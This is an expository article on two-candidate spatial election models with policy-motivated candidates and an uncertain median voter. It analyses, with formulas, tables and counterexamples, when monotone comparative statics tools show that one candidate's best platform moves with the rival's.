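# Monotone best responses in two-candidate location games: when a candidate's optimal position moves with the rival's position

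## The game: two candidates, one line and an uncertain median voter

A two-candidate location game models an election as a contest over positions. The possible policies form a line from left to right, which may represent a tax rate, the size of a budget or a general ideological leaning. Each candidate announces a point on the line, the voters compare the two points, and the winner carries out the announced policy. The economist Harold Hotelling suggested the idea in 1929, in an article mainly about firms that choose prices and locations, and Anthony Downs built a theory of party competition on it in 1957. Later models added candidates who care about policy for its own sake and candidates who are unsure where the voters stand. When a model has both features, a candidate's best position generally depends on the rival's position.

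Two candidates, L and R, each announce a position, called a platform. L's platform is x and R's is y. Each voter has an ideal point, the policy they like best, and likes other policies less the further they are from it. Osborne (1995), in *Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule*, sets out the standard assumptions that everybody votes and that they choose the nearer platform. If x is to the left of y, a voter whose ideal point is the midpoint m = (x + y)/2 is indifferent, while voters to the left of m choose L and voters to the right choose R.

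The median voter, whose ideal point is in the middle when voters are ordered by ideal point, therefore decides the election. If that ideal point is left of m, the median voter and everyone further left form a majority for L. By the same argument, R wins if it is right of m. So the candidates can ignore the other voters, and Duggan (2004), in *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium*, uses this fact to replace the electorate with a single representative voter.

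The candidates do not know where the median voter stands. They share a belief about it, given by a distribution F with density f, where F(z) is the probability that the median voter's ideal point lies at or to the left of z. When x is left of y, L wins with probability F(m). If F is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the platforms are 0.2 and 0.6, the midpoint m is 0.4 and L wins with probability 0.4. When x is right of y, L wins with probability 1 − F(m). If the platforms coincide, each candidate wins with probability 1/2.

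The candidates announce their platforms at the same time. A best response for L is a platform that maximizes L's expected payoff given R's platform, and there may be more than one. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of platforms that are best responses to each other, so neither candidate would gain by changing platform alone.

### Candidates who only want to win

Hotelling and Downs studied office-motivated candidates, who care only about winning. Suppose first that everyone knows where the median voter stands. Osborne gives a short proof that both candidates must then stand there too. Either candidate can force a tie by copying the other, so neither loses in equilibrium. If they tied anywhere other than at the median, either could move to the median and win outright. Hotelling thought he saw this in American politics. In a passage that Miller quotes, he wrote of the Republicans and Democrats that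 "each party strives to make its platform as much like the other's as possible".

When the median voter's position is uncertain, office-motivated candidates still converge, now at the median of F, the point with half the probability on either side. Duggan credits this result to Randall Calvert's 1985 article on candidate motivation. Away from equilibrium, however, there is little to learn from tracking these candidates' best responses. Gehlbach points out in *Formal Models of Domestic Politics* that when the median is known, every position closer to it than the rival's is equally good. When the median is uncertain, there may be no best response. Suppose R's position, y, is to the right of the median of F. L's chance of winning rises towards F(y) as L approaches y from the left, but drops to one half when L reaches y. L therefore has no best response, because no position short of y is the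 closest to it.

### Candidates who care about policy, with a known median

A policy-motivated candidate cares which policy takes effect, whoever wins. Donald Wittman brought such candidates into the formal theory in *Candidates with policy preferences* (Wittman 1977). The candidates' ideal points are t_L and t_R, with t_L on the left. If both candidates know where the median voter stands, and the median lies between t_L and t_R, they again both announce the median rather than positions closer to their ideal points. Duggan attributes the result to Wittman, Calvert and John Roemer, whose version dates from 1994.

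Suppose the median voter is at 0.5, L's ideal point is 0, R's is 1, and L announces 0.3. R wins with any platform between 0.3 and 0.7, and prefers those furthest to the right. If R announces 0.69, R wins and gets a policy far better for R than 0.3. L can then win by moving to 0.32. Whenever one candidate is away from the median, the other can profitably undercut, and this stops only when both are at 0.5. A candidate who then leaves the median loses, and the policy is still 0.5. Squintani, in *Political Economy Theory and Experiments*, notes that every platform is therefore a best response to a rival at the median.

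R has no exact best response to 0.3, because platforms closer to 0.7 are better (0.699 beats 0.69, for example) but 0.7 only ties. L also narrows the range of platforms with which R can win by moving toward the centre. If L shifts right from 0.3 to 0.4, the upper limit of that range shifts left from 0.7 to 0.6. In this game, a candidate's reply tends to move in the opposite direction to the rival.

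The result requires the median to lie between the two ideal points. Osborne works out the case where it does not. Suppose both ideal points are to the left of the median, say at 0.1 and 0.3 with the median at 0.5. R can then announce 0.3 and win, and L, standing anywhere at or to the left of 0.3, cannot improve on that outcome.

### Why uncertainty separates them

When the median is known, a tiny move can turn a certain loss into a certain win. Osborne argues that this jump is what makes policy-motivated candidates converge. When the candidates know only F, a small concession raises the chance of winning only slightly, and each candidate has to decide how much to concede.

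The candidates will not announce the same policy in equilibrium. If they did, at least one of them would prefer a different policy, since their ideal points differ. That candidate could move slightly towards their own ideal point and would then win with positive probability, which would give them a policy they prefer. If they lost, the policy would be the same as before they moved. With a known median and both platforms located there, the move would gain nothing, because the candidate who moved away would be sure to lose.

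Several authors reached this conclusion by different routes. Wittman (1983), in *Candidate Motivation*, gave his candidates an interest in winning as well as policy preferences. According to Osborne, he, like Hansson and Stuart in 1984, took the probability of winning as a given function of the platforms, whereas Roemer derived it from uncertainty about the median voter, the approach behind F(m). Calvert, whose work Duggan and Fey (2004), in *Electoral Competition with Policy-Motivated Candidates*, describe as building on Wittman's two articles, found that the gap between the platforms closes as the uncertainty vanishes, and Roemer found the same. These results apply where an equilibrium exists, a condition that Osborne (2025) includes in *Electoral competition*.

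The argument also depends on commitment, meaning that voters must believe the winner will carry out the announced platform. If they do not, announcements carry no information and the winner enacts their own ideal point, so the candidates have no real choice of platform.

### L's payoff

Let u(z) be L's payoff when policy z takes effect. It is highest at t_L and falls as z moves away on either side; the rule that describes how fast it falls is L's loss function. Rodríguez and Zambrano (2021), in *Monotone Comparative Statics in the Calvert-Wittman Model*, assume in addition that u is strictly concave, so that each further step away from t_L hurts more than the last. For x to the left of y, L's expected payoff is

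F(m)u(x) + [1 − F(m)]u(y),

and collecting terms gives

F(m)[u(x) − u(y)] + u(y).

The last term, u(y), is L's payoff if R wins, and L cannot affect it. L therefore maximises the product in front, which is the chance of winning multiplied by how much better L's own platform is for L than R's. R's payoff has the same form. If v is R's payoff from policy, R cannot affect v(x) and so maximises [1 − F(m)][v(y) − v(x)].

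Moving towards R raises L's chance of winning but reduces its gain from winning. If L moves right by a small amount d, the midpoint m moves by d/2, and L's chance of winning rises by about f(m)d/2. The benefit to L is this increase times the gain from winning. The expected loss comes from L getting a worse policy when it wins, which happens with probability F(m). If u and F are smooth, the benefit and expected loss from a small move are equal at a best response strictly between t_L and y.

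The chance of winning may jump when the platforms meet, and an office-motivated candidate's payoff then jumps with it. A policy-motivated candidate's payoff does not, because it depends on the product of that chance and the gain from winning, which is zero when the platforms meet. On a bounded line, L therefore always has at least one best response.

### Where a best response can lie

The formula implies that L's best responses always lie between L's ideal point and the rival's platform. Rodríguez and Zambrano prove this for either candidate, assuming that F is continuous and puts some probability on every part of the line, so that F is strictly increasing and each candidate always has some chance of winning.

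In the usual case, R's platform y is to the right of t_L. If L copies R, L's gain from winning is zero, so L can always secure a product of zero.

- Suppose L goes beyond R, to some x > y. Then x is further from t_L than y is, on the same side, so L likes x less than y. The gain is negative, and copying R would have been better.
- Copying R is not best either. At any platform from t_L up to but not including y, L has a positive chance of winning and a positive gain from doing so.
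- Suppose L goes to the left of t_L. Moving back to t_L shifts the midpoint right, which raises the chance of winning, and it also gives L their favourite policy. L gains on both counts.

L's best responses therefore lie in the interval from t_L up to, but not including, y. If y is to the left of t_L, the mirrored argument shows that they lie between y and t_L, again excluding y. If R stands at t_L, L's only best response is to stand there too, because any other platform would risk replacing L's favourite policy with a worse one. The same results hold for R, with t_R in place of t_L. The proof doesn't require concavity, only that each candidate's payoff keeps falling as policy moves away from their ideal point in either direction.

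The order of the platforms in equilibrium now follows. Could R's platform be at or to the left of t_L? L's best response would then be at or to the right of R's platform, and no further right than t_L. But t_L is left of t_R, so R's best response to such an x would be strictly to its right, a contradiction. Hence y is to the right of t_L, which puts x at or to the right of t_L and strictly to the left of y. R, for their part, would answer an x at or beyond t_R with a platform no further right than x. Since y is in fact to the right of x, x must be to the left of t_R, and R's best response then stops at t_R. Altogether,

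t_L ≤ x < y ≤ t_R.

Rodríguez and Zambrano call this partial convergence. The candidates may move towards each other from their ideal points, but they never meet or cross.

The inequalities must be weak because a candidate may concede nothing. Let the median voter be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, let t_L be 0, and let L's loss be the distance from 0. The product L maximises is (y² − x²)/2, which is largest at x = 0 whatever R does. If the loss is instead the square of the distance, a small first step away from the ideal point adds almost nothing to L's loss, so L always moves away from it.

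### The baseline example

The running example uses squared-distance loss, which is the usual choice and a convenient one. Let policies lie between 0 and 1, let F be uniform on that interval, so that F(z) = z, and let the ideal points be t_L = 0 and t_R = 1. L's payoff from policy z is then −z², and R's is −(1 − z)². Duggan uses the same specification. L's chance of winning is (x + y)/2, the gain from winning is y² − x², and L chooses x to maximize their product.

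Quadratic loss makes the model less realistic because it implies that somebody at one end of the line sees a large difference between two moderate policies. Osborne was uncomfortable with this implication for voters and knew of no convincing evidence that payoffs are concave. The same doubt applies to candidates.

A few trial values show what is at stake when R moves. The entries are L's chance of winning times the gain from winning.

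| L's platform | R at 0.8 | R at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.256 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.576 |
| 0.4 | 0.288 | 0.588 |

L does better at 0.2 than at 0.4 against a rival at 0.8, but against a rival at 1 the larger concession, 0.4, is better. Rodríguez and Zambrano's intuition is that losing is more painful for L the further away R stands, so L should be willing to give up more to avoid it.

This may not always settle whether L's best platform moves right when R's does. When R moves right, the midpoint also moves right, so L wins more often and has to carry out any concession more often. The median voter may also be less likely to be near the new midpoint, in which case a concession raises L's chance of winning by less. And when the median was known, L's best reply moved in the opposite direction to R's platform.

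## How to tell which way an optimum moves: increasing differences and single crossing

Suppose someone chooses x to maximise a payoff g(x, s), where s is a parameter outside their control. Does the best x rise when s rises? Economists call the study of such questions comparative statics. Whether L should move right when R does is one example, where x is L's platform and s is R's platform y. The parameter s could also be L's own ideal point t_L.

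The traditional method uses calculus. If g is smooth and the best x is not at the edge of the range, the slope of g in x is zero there. Write g_xx for the rate at which that slope changes as x rises, and g_xs for the rate at which it changes as s rises. When s goes up a little, x has to move so that the slope stays at zero, and the implicit function theorem gives

dx/ds = −g_xs / g_xx.

The theorem requires the second-order condition for a peak that g_xx is negative. The best x then rises with s if g_xs is positive, meaning that a higher s raises the marginal gain from moving right.

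This formula gives the size of the move as well as its direction, while the methods below give only the direction. But it needs derivatives, a unique best choice and an optimum away from the edge, unlike that of the candidate with linear loss in the previous section, who stays at 0 whatever R does. The formula also tracks only one peak of the payoff. If there are two peaks, a small change in s can make one overtake the other, and the best x then jumps.

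### Payoffs with more than one peak

The usual safeguard is to assume that payoffs are quasi-concave, which means that they never dip between two higher values. Roemer (2001), in *Political Competition*, found that this fails in about as simple an election as one could write down. Two parties each propose an income tax rate to pay for a public good. Incomes are uniform between 0 and 1, and the parties' forecast of the vote share may be wrong by up to 20 percentage points either way. Party 1 represents a voter with an income of 0.45, whose favourite tax rate is 0.55. Party 2 represents a voter with an income of 0.55 and proposes 0.46 in equilibrium. Roemer's formulas then give party 1 the following payoffs:

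| Party 1's tax rate | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.0972 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.0918 |
| 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.0992 |
| 0.80 | 0.175 | 0.0924 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.0972 |

The payoff dips on both sides of the best reply, 0.54. If party 1 proposes 0.10, it is sure to lose, and the tax rate is its rival's 0.46. If it proposes 0.30, it might win and have to carry out a policy it likes less than its rival's. Roemer called the model "badly behaved" because even this example, with smooth preferences and a chance of winning that is linear in the policies, lacks the property that the standard proof of equilibrium relies on.

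The dips are less serious than they look, because they occur at tax rates that party 1 would never choose. The payoff in this example has a single hump over the rates that party 1 prefers to its rival's and that have some chance of winning. Roemer's argument for this relies on the logarithm of the chance of winning being concave, which is not true of every electorate. Suppose the median voter is almost certainly near 0.45 or near 0.75, L's ideal point is 0 and R stands at 1. L can stay close to 0 and win only in the first case, or move a little past 0.5 and win in both. A platform in between moves L away from its ideal point for hardly any extra chance of winning, so L's payoff has two peaks.

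### Comparing two choices at a time

Order-based methods avoid these difficulties by comparing choices in pairs, without asking what the payoff does in between. Let x' be a higher choice than x, and s' a higher parameter value than s. The payoff g has increasing differences if, for every such pair of choices and pair of parameter values,

g(x', s') − g(x, s') ≥ g(x', s) − g(x, s).

In words, the gain from the higher choice is at least as large when the parameter is higher. For a smooth payoff, this is equivalent to g_xs ≥ 0 everywhere, the only condition kept from the calculus method. The trial values from the baseline example satisfy the inequality. Moving from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers L's payoff by 0.012 when R is at 0.8 (from 0.300 to 0.288) and raises it by 0.012 when R is at 1 (from 0.576 to 0.588).

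To tell which way an optimum moves, however, we need only the sign of these gains, not their size. Single crossing therefore restricts only the sign. It requires that if x' is at least as good as x at s, then x' is strictly better than x at s'. Rodríguez and Zambrano assume this strict form for the election game. In the weak form, a tie at s may remain a tie at s', but a strict preference for x' must remain strict. The name comes from the payoff difference between x' and x, which can cross zero only once as s rises, from negative to positive.

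| | Low s | High s |
|---|---|---|
| Low x | 1 | 5 |
| High x | 3 | 6 |

Here the gain from the high choice shrinks from 2 to 1, so the payoff does not have increasing differences. It does satisfy single crossing, because the high choice is better in both columns. If the last entry were 4 instead of 6, single crossing would fail too.

Let x be any best choice at s, and let x' be any best choice at the higher value s'. We no longer assume that x' is larger than x. The strict form implies that x' is at least as large as x.

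- Suppose instead that x' is smaller than x.
- Since x is a best choice at s, it is at least as good there as x'. So the higher of the two choices is at least as good at the lower parameter value.
- By strict single crossing, x is then strictly better than x' at s'.
- But x' is a best choice at s', which is a contradiction.

Economists call this a revealed-preference argument because it uses only the fact that someone chose x when x' was available, and chose x' when x was available. It needs no derivatives or concavity, and the payoff may have any number of peaks, but it assumes that best choices exist. If there are several at some values of s, the result holds however one picks among them, so every selection from the set of optima is non-decreasing.

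The sum of two payoffs that satisfy single crossing may not satisfy it, as Vives and Vravosinos (2024) mention in their survey *Strategic complementarity in games*. Suppose a payoff has two parts. Switching from the lower to the higher choice raises the first part by 3 at low s and by 1 at high s, and lowers the second by 2 at both. Each part satisfies single crossing, but the total change is a gain of 1 at low s and a loss of 1 at high s, so their sum does not. By contrast, if both parts have increasing differences, so does their sum. This difference matters in elections, where an expected payoff is a sum over the possible winners.

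### The two theorems, and what to do about ties

Donald Topkis proved the classic result in 1978. If someone chooses a single number from a fixed set of options, then under increasing differences the set of best choices moves up as s rises. In particular, the smallest and largest best choices never fall. When someone chooses several numbers at once, the theorem also requires supermodularity, which means that raising one number makes it more worthwhile to raise the others. A candidate on a line chooses only one number, so this condition holds automatically.

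Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, found a necessary and sufficient condition for the set of best choices to move up with s, whatever the set of options. When the choice is a single number, the condition is the weak form of single crossing.

Single crossing is needed to guarantee that the optimum doesn't fall as s rises, whatever the set of options. For a particular set, the optimum may not fall even if single crossing fails. Suppose options 1, 2 and 3 have payoffs of 0, 1 and 2 at low s, and 1, 0 and 2 at high s. Single crossing fails because option 2 beats option 1 at low s and loses to it at high s. The optimum still doesn't fall, because option 3 is best at both values of s. Without option 3, the optimum drops from 2 to 1. So a violation of single crossing somewhere in an election game doesn't imply that a candidate's best response ever moves the wrong way.

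"Moves up" also needs a definition when there are ties. Under the weak form of single crossing, 0.2 and 0.4 might both be optimal at s and at s'. Someone who chose 0.4 at s and 0.2 at s' would then have moved down, although nothing about the problem favours lower choices. Topkis, and Milgrom and Shannon, therefore compare whole sets of optimal choices using the strong set order. Set B is higher than set A in this order if, for any element of A and any element of B, the smaller of the two is in A and the larger is in B.

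By this definition, {0.4, 0.5} is higher than {0.2, 0.4}. But {0.3, 0.5} is not, even though its smallest and largest elements are both higher. If we take 0.4 from {0.2, 0.4} and 0.3 from {0.3, 0.5}, the smaller number, 0.3, is missing from {0.2, 0.4}. Under strict single crossing, every best choice at s' is at least as large as every best choice at s, so such overlaps cannot occur. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, call the lower set in this case "completely lower".

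Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2006) recommended these methods to political scientists in *Monotone Comparative Statics for Models of Politics*, partly because the methods can replace assumptions that are hard to justify on substantive grounds. Another reason was that researchers can test the predictions with ordinal data, which rank observations without measuring the distances between them. This is convenient for a prediction about left and right, but the election model itself is not ordinal, since its voters compare distances and the midpoint depends on the scale.

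### Weaker conditions

Vives and Vravosinos describe a still weaker condition, interval dominance, which John Quah and Bruno Strulovici introduced in 2009. It requires single crossing for a pair of choices only when, at the lower parameter value, the higher choice is at least as good as every choice between the two. An optimal choice always meets this requirement, so the optimum still moves up, and there are fewer comparisons to check. Vives and Vravosinos also explain that when every player's best response in a game is monotone, Tarski's fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium even if payoffs are not quasi-concave or smooth.

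Two recent extensions mainly help with choices in several dimensions. Amir and Rietzke compare just two problems, such as a firm under a tax and the same firm under a subsidy. They show that neither problem has to satisfy the multidimensional condition if some third problem between them does. On a line, their condition reduces to single crossing, so it adds nothing when a candidate chooses a single number.

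The standard theory assumes that the options form a lattice, meaning that any two have a single lowest option above both and a single highest option below both. *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2019, revised March 2026) allows several such options and extends the equilibrium results to what it calls pseudo quasi-supermodular games. Points on a line already form a lattice, but the extension would matter for candidates who randomise over platforms that cover several issues.

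### A chance multiplied by a gain

L's problem has a feature that makes one more condition useful. L maximises a product, F(m)[u(x) − u(y)], and it is natural to think about the factors of a product in percentages. A positive function h is log-supermodular if

h(x', s') / h(x, s') ≥ h(x', s) / h(x, s)

whenever x' is above x and s' is above s. The proportional gain from the higher choice is then at least as large when the parameter is higher. This is the same as saying that the logarithm of h has increasing differences.

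| | Low s | High s |
|---|---|---|
| Low x | 10 | 4 |
| High x | 15 | 8 |

The higher choice raises the payoff by 50 per cent at low s and 100 per cent at high s, so the payoff is log-supermodular. It does not have increasing differences, because the absolute gain falls from 5 to 4. Conversely, a payoff that goes from 1 to 2 at low s and from 10 to 13 at high s has increasing differences but is not log-supermodular. Log-supermodularity does imply the weak form of single crossing, because if the ratio of the higher choice's payoff to the lower choice's is at least 1 at low s, it is at least 1 at high s.

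Taking logarithms turns L's product into the sum

log F(m) + log[u(x) − u(y)].

Taking the logarithm doesn't change which platforms are best, because the logarithm is an increasing function. It also turns the product of the chance of winning and the gain from winning into a sum. Sums of functions with increasing differences also have increasing differences, so one can examine the two factors separately. If both are log-supermodular, so is their product. Roemer takes logarithms of the same product for a different purpose. He obtains the single hump from the fact that a sum of concave functions is concave.

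Logarithms exist only for positive numbers, and L's gain is negative for platforms that L likes less than R's. The revealed-preference argument still works, because it only has to exclude the case where R moves right and L's new best response is to the left of the old one. In that case, both responses lie between t_L and R's original platform, where L's chance and gain are positive.

The conditions still needed depend on which parameter changes. L's ideal point t_L appears only in the second term, so a condition on the gain from winning is enough. Rodríguez and Zambrano assume that this gain is strictly log-supermodular. R's platform y appears in both terms, and its effects through them may have opposite signs.

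## When a candidate's best platform follows the rival's

Rodríguez and Zambrano assume that the candidates' expected payoffs satisfy strict single crossing, rather than deriving the overall effect of R's move on L from the shapes of u and F. Monotone best responses then follow in a few lines, but finding out which electorates and loss functions satisfy the assumption takes longer. Rodríguez and Zambrano leave the search for conditions on the candidates' beliefs that could replace the assumption to future research.

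### The assumption

Write U_L(x, y) and U_R(x, y) for the candidates' expected payoffs. Take two platforms for L, x and x', and two for R, y and y', in the order

t_L ≤ x < x' < y < y' ≤ t_R.

For L, the assumption is

if U_L(x', y) ≥ U_L(x, y), then U_L(x', y') > U_L(x, y').

L's more moderate platform is x', because it is closer to R. So if moderating is at least as good for L as not moderating when R is near, it is strictly better when R is far away. R's more moderate platform is y, and L is nearer to R at x' than at x. The condition for R is therefore

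if U_R(x', y) ≥ U_R(x', y'), then U_R(x, y) > U_R(x, y').

Rodríguez and Zambrano justify this by their intuition that losing is more painful the further away the rival stands. That is a good reason, but it concerns only the gain from winning and leaves out how the rival's move affects the chance of winning.

Other authors use "single crossing" for conditions on voters, which do not determine how a candidate responds to a rival. Roemer uses it for the requirement that at most one type of voter is indifferent between two given policies. Bos and Judd (2026), in *Electoral Competition into Collective Policymaking*, show that a condition of this kind holds in their model, where the winner of an election then bargains with other officeholders, so a single point divides the two candidates' supporters. In the game here, voters choose the nearer platform, so the dividing point is always the midpoint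 m.

### From the assumption to the response

Suppose R moves right from y to y', with both positions between t_L and t_R. Let b be L's largest best response to y, and let b' be L's smallest best response to y'. Rodríguez and Zambrano show that b' is at least as large as b.

- If y equals t_L, L's only best response to it is t_L. Since b' cannot be to the left of t_L, the claim holds.
- If y is to the right of t_L, suppose that b' is smaller than b. L's best responses lie between t_L and the rival, so t_L ≤ b' < b < y < y' ≤ t_R. This is the order in which the assumption applies.
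- The revealed-preference argument then applies. Since b is at least as good as b' against y, it is strictly better against y', so b' cannot be a best response to y'.

The argument for R runs in the opposite direction. Suppose R's best response falls from c to c' when L moves right from x to x'. Then c' is more moderate than c, and it is at least as good for R when L is at x'. Since L is further away at x, the assumption implies that c' is strictly better than c there. This contradicts c being a best response to x, so R's best response cannot fall when L moves right.

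The proof covers only rivals who stand between the two ideal points, but equilibrium platforms always lie there.

When L moves right, it makes a concession, but when R moves right, it retreats towards its own ideal point. If best responses are monotone, R responds to a concession by L by moving right too, which means conceding less. Similarly, L concedes more when R becomes more extreme. Candidates with monotone best responses therefore moderate more against extreme rivals than against moderate ones.

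### What changes when R moves right

Write u′(x) for the slope of u at x, which is negative to the right of t_L. L's marginal payoff from moving right is

f(m)[u(x) − u(y)]/2 + F(m)u′(x).

This is the benefit of a concession minus the expected loss from it, and it is zero at a best response strictly between t_L and y. Its derivative with respect to y, with x held fixed, shows whether L wants to move when y changes. The derivative has three terms, which the last column evaluates in the baseline example with R at 1 and L at its best response of 1/3.

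| When R moves right | Change in L's marginal payoff | Baseline example |
|---|---|---|
| Losing hurts L more | plus f(m)/2 times the steepness of L's loss at y | +1 |
| L wins more often, so a concession costs more | minus f(m)/2 times the steepness of L's loss at x | −1/3 |
| The density at the midpoint changes | plus f′(m)/4 times the gain from winning | 0 |

Rodríguez and Zambrano's justification corresponds to the effect in the top row. The effect in the middle row always opposes it. The effect in the bottom row can have either sign, depending on whether the median voter is more or less likely to be near the new midpoint than near the old one.

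In the baseline example the sum is 2/3, so L moves right. L's marginal payoff falls at a rate of 2 as x rises, so L moves (2/3)/2 = 1/3 as far as R.

### A condition on the slope

The three terms become easier to compare at a best response, where the marginal payoff is zero and so

u(x) − u(y) = 2F(m)|u′(x)| / f(m).

Substitute this into the bottom row, add up the rows and divide by f(m)|u′(x)|/2. L's best response does not fall as R moves right if

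|u′(y)| / |u′(x)| ≥ 1 − F(m)f′(m)/f(m)².

The left side measures how much steeper L's loss is at R's platform than at L's own. The right side is 1 where the density is flat, less than 1 where it is rising, and more than 1 where it is falling. The same steps for R, whose payoff from policy is v, give

|v′(x)| / |v′(y)| ≥ 1 + [1 − F(m)]f′(m)/f(m)².

The sign in front of f′(m) is different because R gains votes by moving left.

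These local conditions determine whether a best response slopes up or down where it is unique and changes smoothly. Strict single crossing implies them at every such point, so a single clear violation between the ideal points refutes it. The converse doesn't hold, because strict single crossing compares every pair of platforms, including pairs far from any best response. A payoff with two peaks could also satisfy the slope condition at each peak while the best response jumps down from one to the other.

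If u and v are concave and the density f has a single peak, at its median, the conditions also show that the favourite is the candidate likely to break the pattern. L's condition can fail only if f is falling at the midpoint m. The midpoint is then to the right of the peak, so L is the favourite. Similarly, R's condition can fail only when R is the favourite. If the underdog moves to a more extreme position, the favourite's lead grows and the median voter is less likely to be close to the midpoint. The favourite may then do better to move part of the way back towards its own preferred position.

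This problem disappears in an evenly balanced election. In *The Case for Responsible Parties*, Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani (2009) study parties whose ideal points are equally far from the centre of a symmetric, smooth density. If their platforms are also equally far from the centre, the midpoint between them is at the centre, where the density is flat. For purely policy-motivated parties, both conditions then require only that a party's loss is at least as steep at the rival's platform as at its own. Strict concavity guarantees this, so each party follows the other near a balanced equilibrium.

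### Linear loss

With a strictly concave payoff, L's loss gets steeper with distance. R's platform is further from t_L than L's is, so the ratio on the left of L's condition is greater than 1, and the condition can hold even if the density falls a little. If the loss is proportional to distance, the ratio is exactly 1, and the condition fails if the density falls at all. The greater harm to L from defeat by a more extreme R then exactly offsets the higher expected loss from a concession, so only the change in density matters.

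L's condition becomes f′(m) ≥ 0, and R's becomes f′(m) ≤ 0. Both can hold at the same midpoint only if the density is flat there, and then neither candidate's best response changes with the rival's position. Suppose the median voter is uniform between 0.2 and 0.8, L's ideal point is 0 and L's loss is linear. L then maximises (x + y − 0.4)(y − x), apart from a constant, so L concedes 0.2 from its ideal point against every rival to the right of 0.2.

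One of Roemer's examples behaves in the same way, although the uncertainty has a different source. His parties know the distribution of voters but make a random error in forecasting the vote, and their loss is linear. Differentiating his first-order conditions shows that the left party's response rises with the rival's platform only where the density of voters is rising at the midpoint, and the right party's only where it is falling.

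Linear loss is still used, for example by Bos and Judd, who combine it with a log-concave density and obtain an essentially unique equilibrium. The slope conditions do not apply directly to their model, because the winner's position also changes what other officeholders can pass. In the simpler game, linear loss and a log-concave density guarantee an equilibrium but not monotone responses.

### Why log-concavity is not enough

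Many existence proofs assume that F and 1 − F are log-concave. Roemer, for example, proves that an equilibrium exists if each candidate's chance of winning is log-concave in their own platform and their payoff from policy is concave. But assuming that F and 1 − F are log-concave works against monotone best responses.

To see why, compare the two factors of L's product in percentages. In the baseline example, let L move from 0.2 to 0.4.

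| | R at 0.8 | R at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L's chance of winning | +20% | +16.7% |
| L's gain from winning | −20% | −12.5% |
| Product | −4% | +2.1% |

In general, not just in the example, L's concession gives up a smaller share of the gain from winning when R is further away, which encourages L to follow R. But the concession also raises L's chance of winning by a smaller percentage, which discourages L from following. This second effect comes from the log-concavity of F, which means that equal steps to the right raise F by smaller and smaller percentages.

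The same conflict shows up in the slope condition. Log-concavity of F is equivalent to F(m)f′(m)/f(m)² ≤ 1, which limits how fast the density can rise, but L's response is monotone only if the density doesn't fall too fast. For R, log-concavity of 1 − F limits how fast the density can fall, but the response is monotone only if the density doesn't rise too fast.

Bernhardt and colleagues use a weaker assumption than log-concavity of 1 − F to prove that there is a unique symmetric equilibrium. They require

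−f′(m)/2 ≤ f(m)² / [1 − F(m)]

from the centre of the distribution to a point halfway to R's ideal point. They note that the normal, uniform, logistic, exponential and Laplace distributions all satisfy the stronger version. For policy-motivated parties with strictly concave payoffs, the inequality ensures that wherever R's marginal payoff is zero, the payoff has a peak and not a trough. In the calculus formula dx/ds = −g_xs/g_xx, this is a restriction on the denominator. Whether the response rises or falls depends on the numerator.

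Log-concavity does help indirectly. Together with strictly concave payoffs, it gives each candidate's payoff a single peak, so the best response is unique and never jumps, which leaves only its slope to check. Without log-concavity, best responses can jump even when the density is symmetric and single-peaked. Duggan describes a game with such a density and quadratic loss in which they jump and there is no equilibrium. Strict single crossing would guarantee an equilibrium, so it must fail in that game.

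### Uniform beliefs

If F is uniform over the relevant range, f′ is zero and the change in density drops out. The effect of R's move on L's marginal payoff is then

f(m)[|u′(y)| − |u′(x)|]/2.

For a smooth, strictly concave payoff, this is positive at every x from t_L up to y, whether or not x is a best response. L's payoff therefore has increasing differences over this range, a stronger condition than single crossing. The same holds for R. So when the median voter's position is uniformly distributed, Rodríguez and Zambrano's assumption follows from the concavity they already assume, at least for smooth payoffs.

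With quadratic loss it is easy to see this directly. Let F(z) = z, and compare L's payoffs from x and from a higher platform x'. After dividing by x' − x, which is positive, L prefers x' or is indifferent exactly when

y² − (x + x')y − (x² + xx' + x'²) + 2t_L(x + x') ≥ 0.

The left side increases with y, at the rate 2y − (x + x'), because y is to the right of both platforms. It can therefore change sign only once as R moves right, from negative to positive. For platforms 0.2 and 0.4, with t_L = 0, the sign changes when R is at about 0.908. L prefers 0.2 against any rival between 0.4 and that point, and 0.4 against any rival farther right.

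The product is not log-supermodular in the two platforms, so comparing percentage increases would not have been enough here. If L moves from 0 to 0.1, the product rises by 10.7 per cent when R is at 0.8, but by only 8.9 per cent when R is at 1. The absolute increase does grow, from 0.0275 to 0.0445.

Letting x' approach x turns the inequality into L's first-order condition. Its solution is the best response to any y to the right of t_L:

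x = [2t_L − y + 2√(y² − t_L·y + t_L²)] / 3.

When t_L is 0, this simplifies to y/3, the response that Duggan derives for the baseline example. R's response there is 2/3 + x/3. If t_L is positive, L's response is t_L when R is also at t_L, and it hardly changes as R starts to move away. Its slope then increases but stays below 1/3. With uniform beliefs and quadratic loss, L therefore always moves in the same direction as R, but at most a third as far.

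### A response that rises and then falls

Now let the median voter's density be a triangle on the interval from 0 to 1, with its peak at 0.5. L's ideal point is still 0, and L's loss is linear. The density is symmetric, and both F and 1 − F are log-concave.

While the midpoint is to the left of the peak, F(m) = 2m², so L maximises (x + y)²(y − x)/2 by choosing x = y/3. This matches the response in the baseline example because a chance of winning proportional to m², multiplied by a linear gain, gives the same product as a linear chance multiplied by a quadratic gain. The midpoint is 2y/3, which reaches the peak when R is at 0.75 and L is at 0.25.

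Beyond the peak, F(m) = 1 − 2(1 − m)² and the density falls. As R moves further right, L's best response moves back to the left, from 0.25 to about 0.214 when R is at 0.9 and about 0.184 when R is at 1.

Comparing L's payoffs from 0.20 and 0.25 confirms that single crossing fails. Each entry is again the chance of winning times the gain from winning.

| L's platform | R at 0.75 | R at 1 |
|---|---|---|
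| 0.20 | 0.248 | 0.544 |
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.539 |

L does better at 0.25 than at 0.20 when R is at 0.75, but worse when R is at 1. As Rodríguez and Zambrano argue, losing to a rival at 1 is worse for L than losing to one at 0.75. But at 0.20 L already has a 68 per cent chance of beating a rival at 1, and moving to 0.25 raises it only to about 72 per cent. With R at 0.75, the same move raises L's chance from about 45 to 50 per cent.

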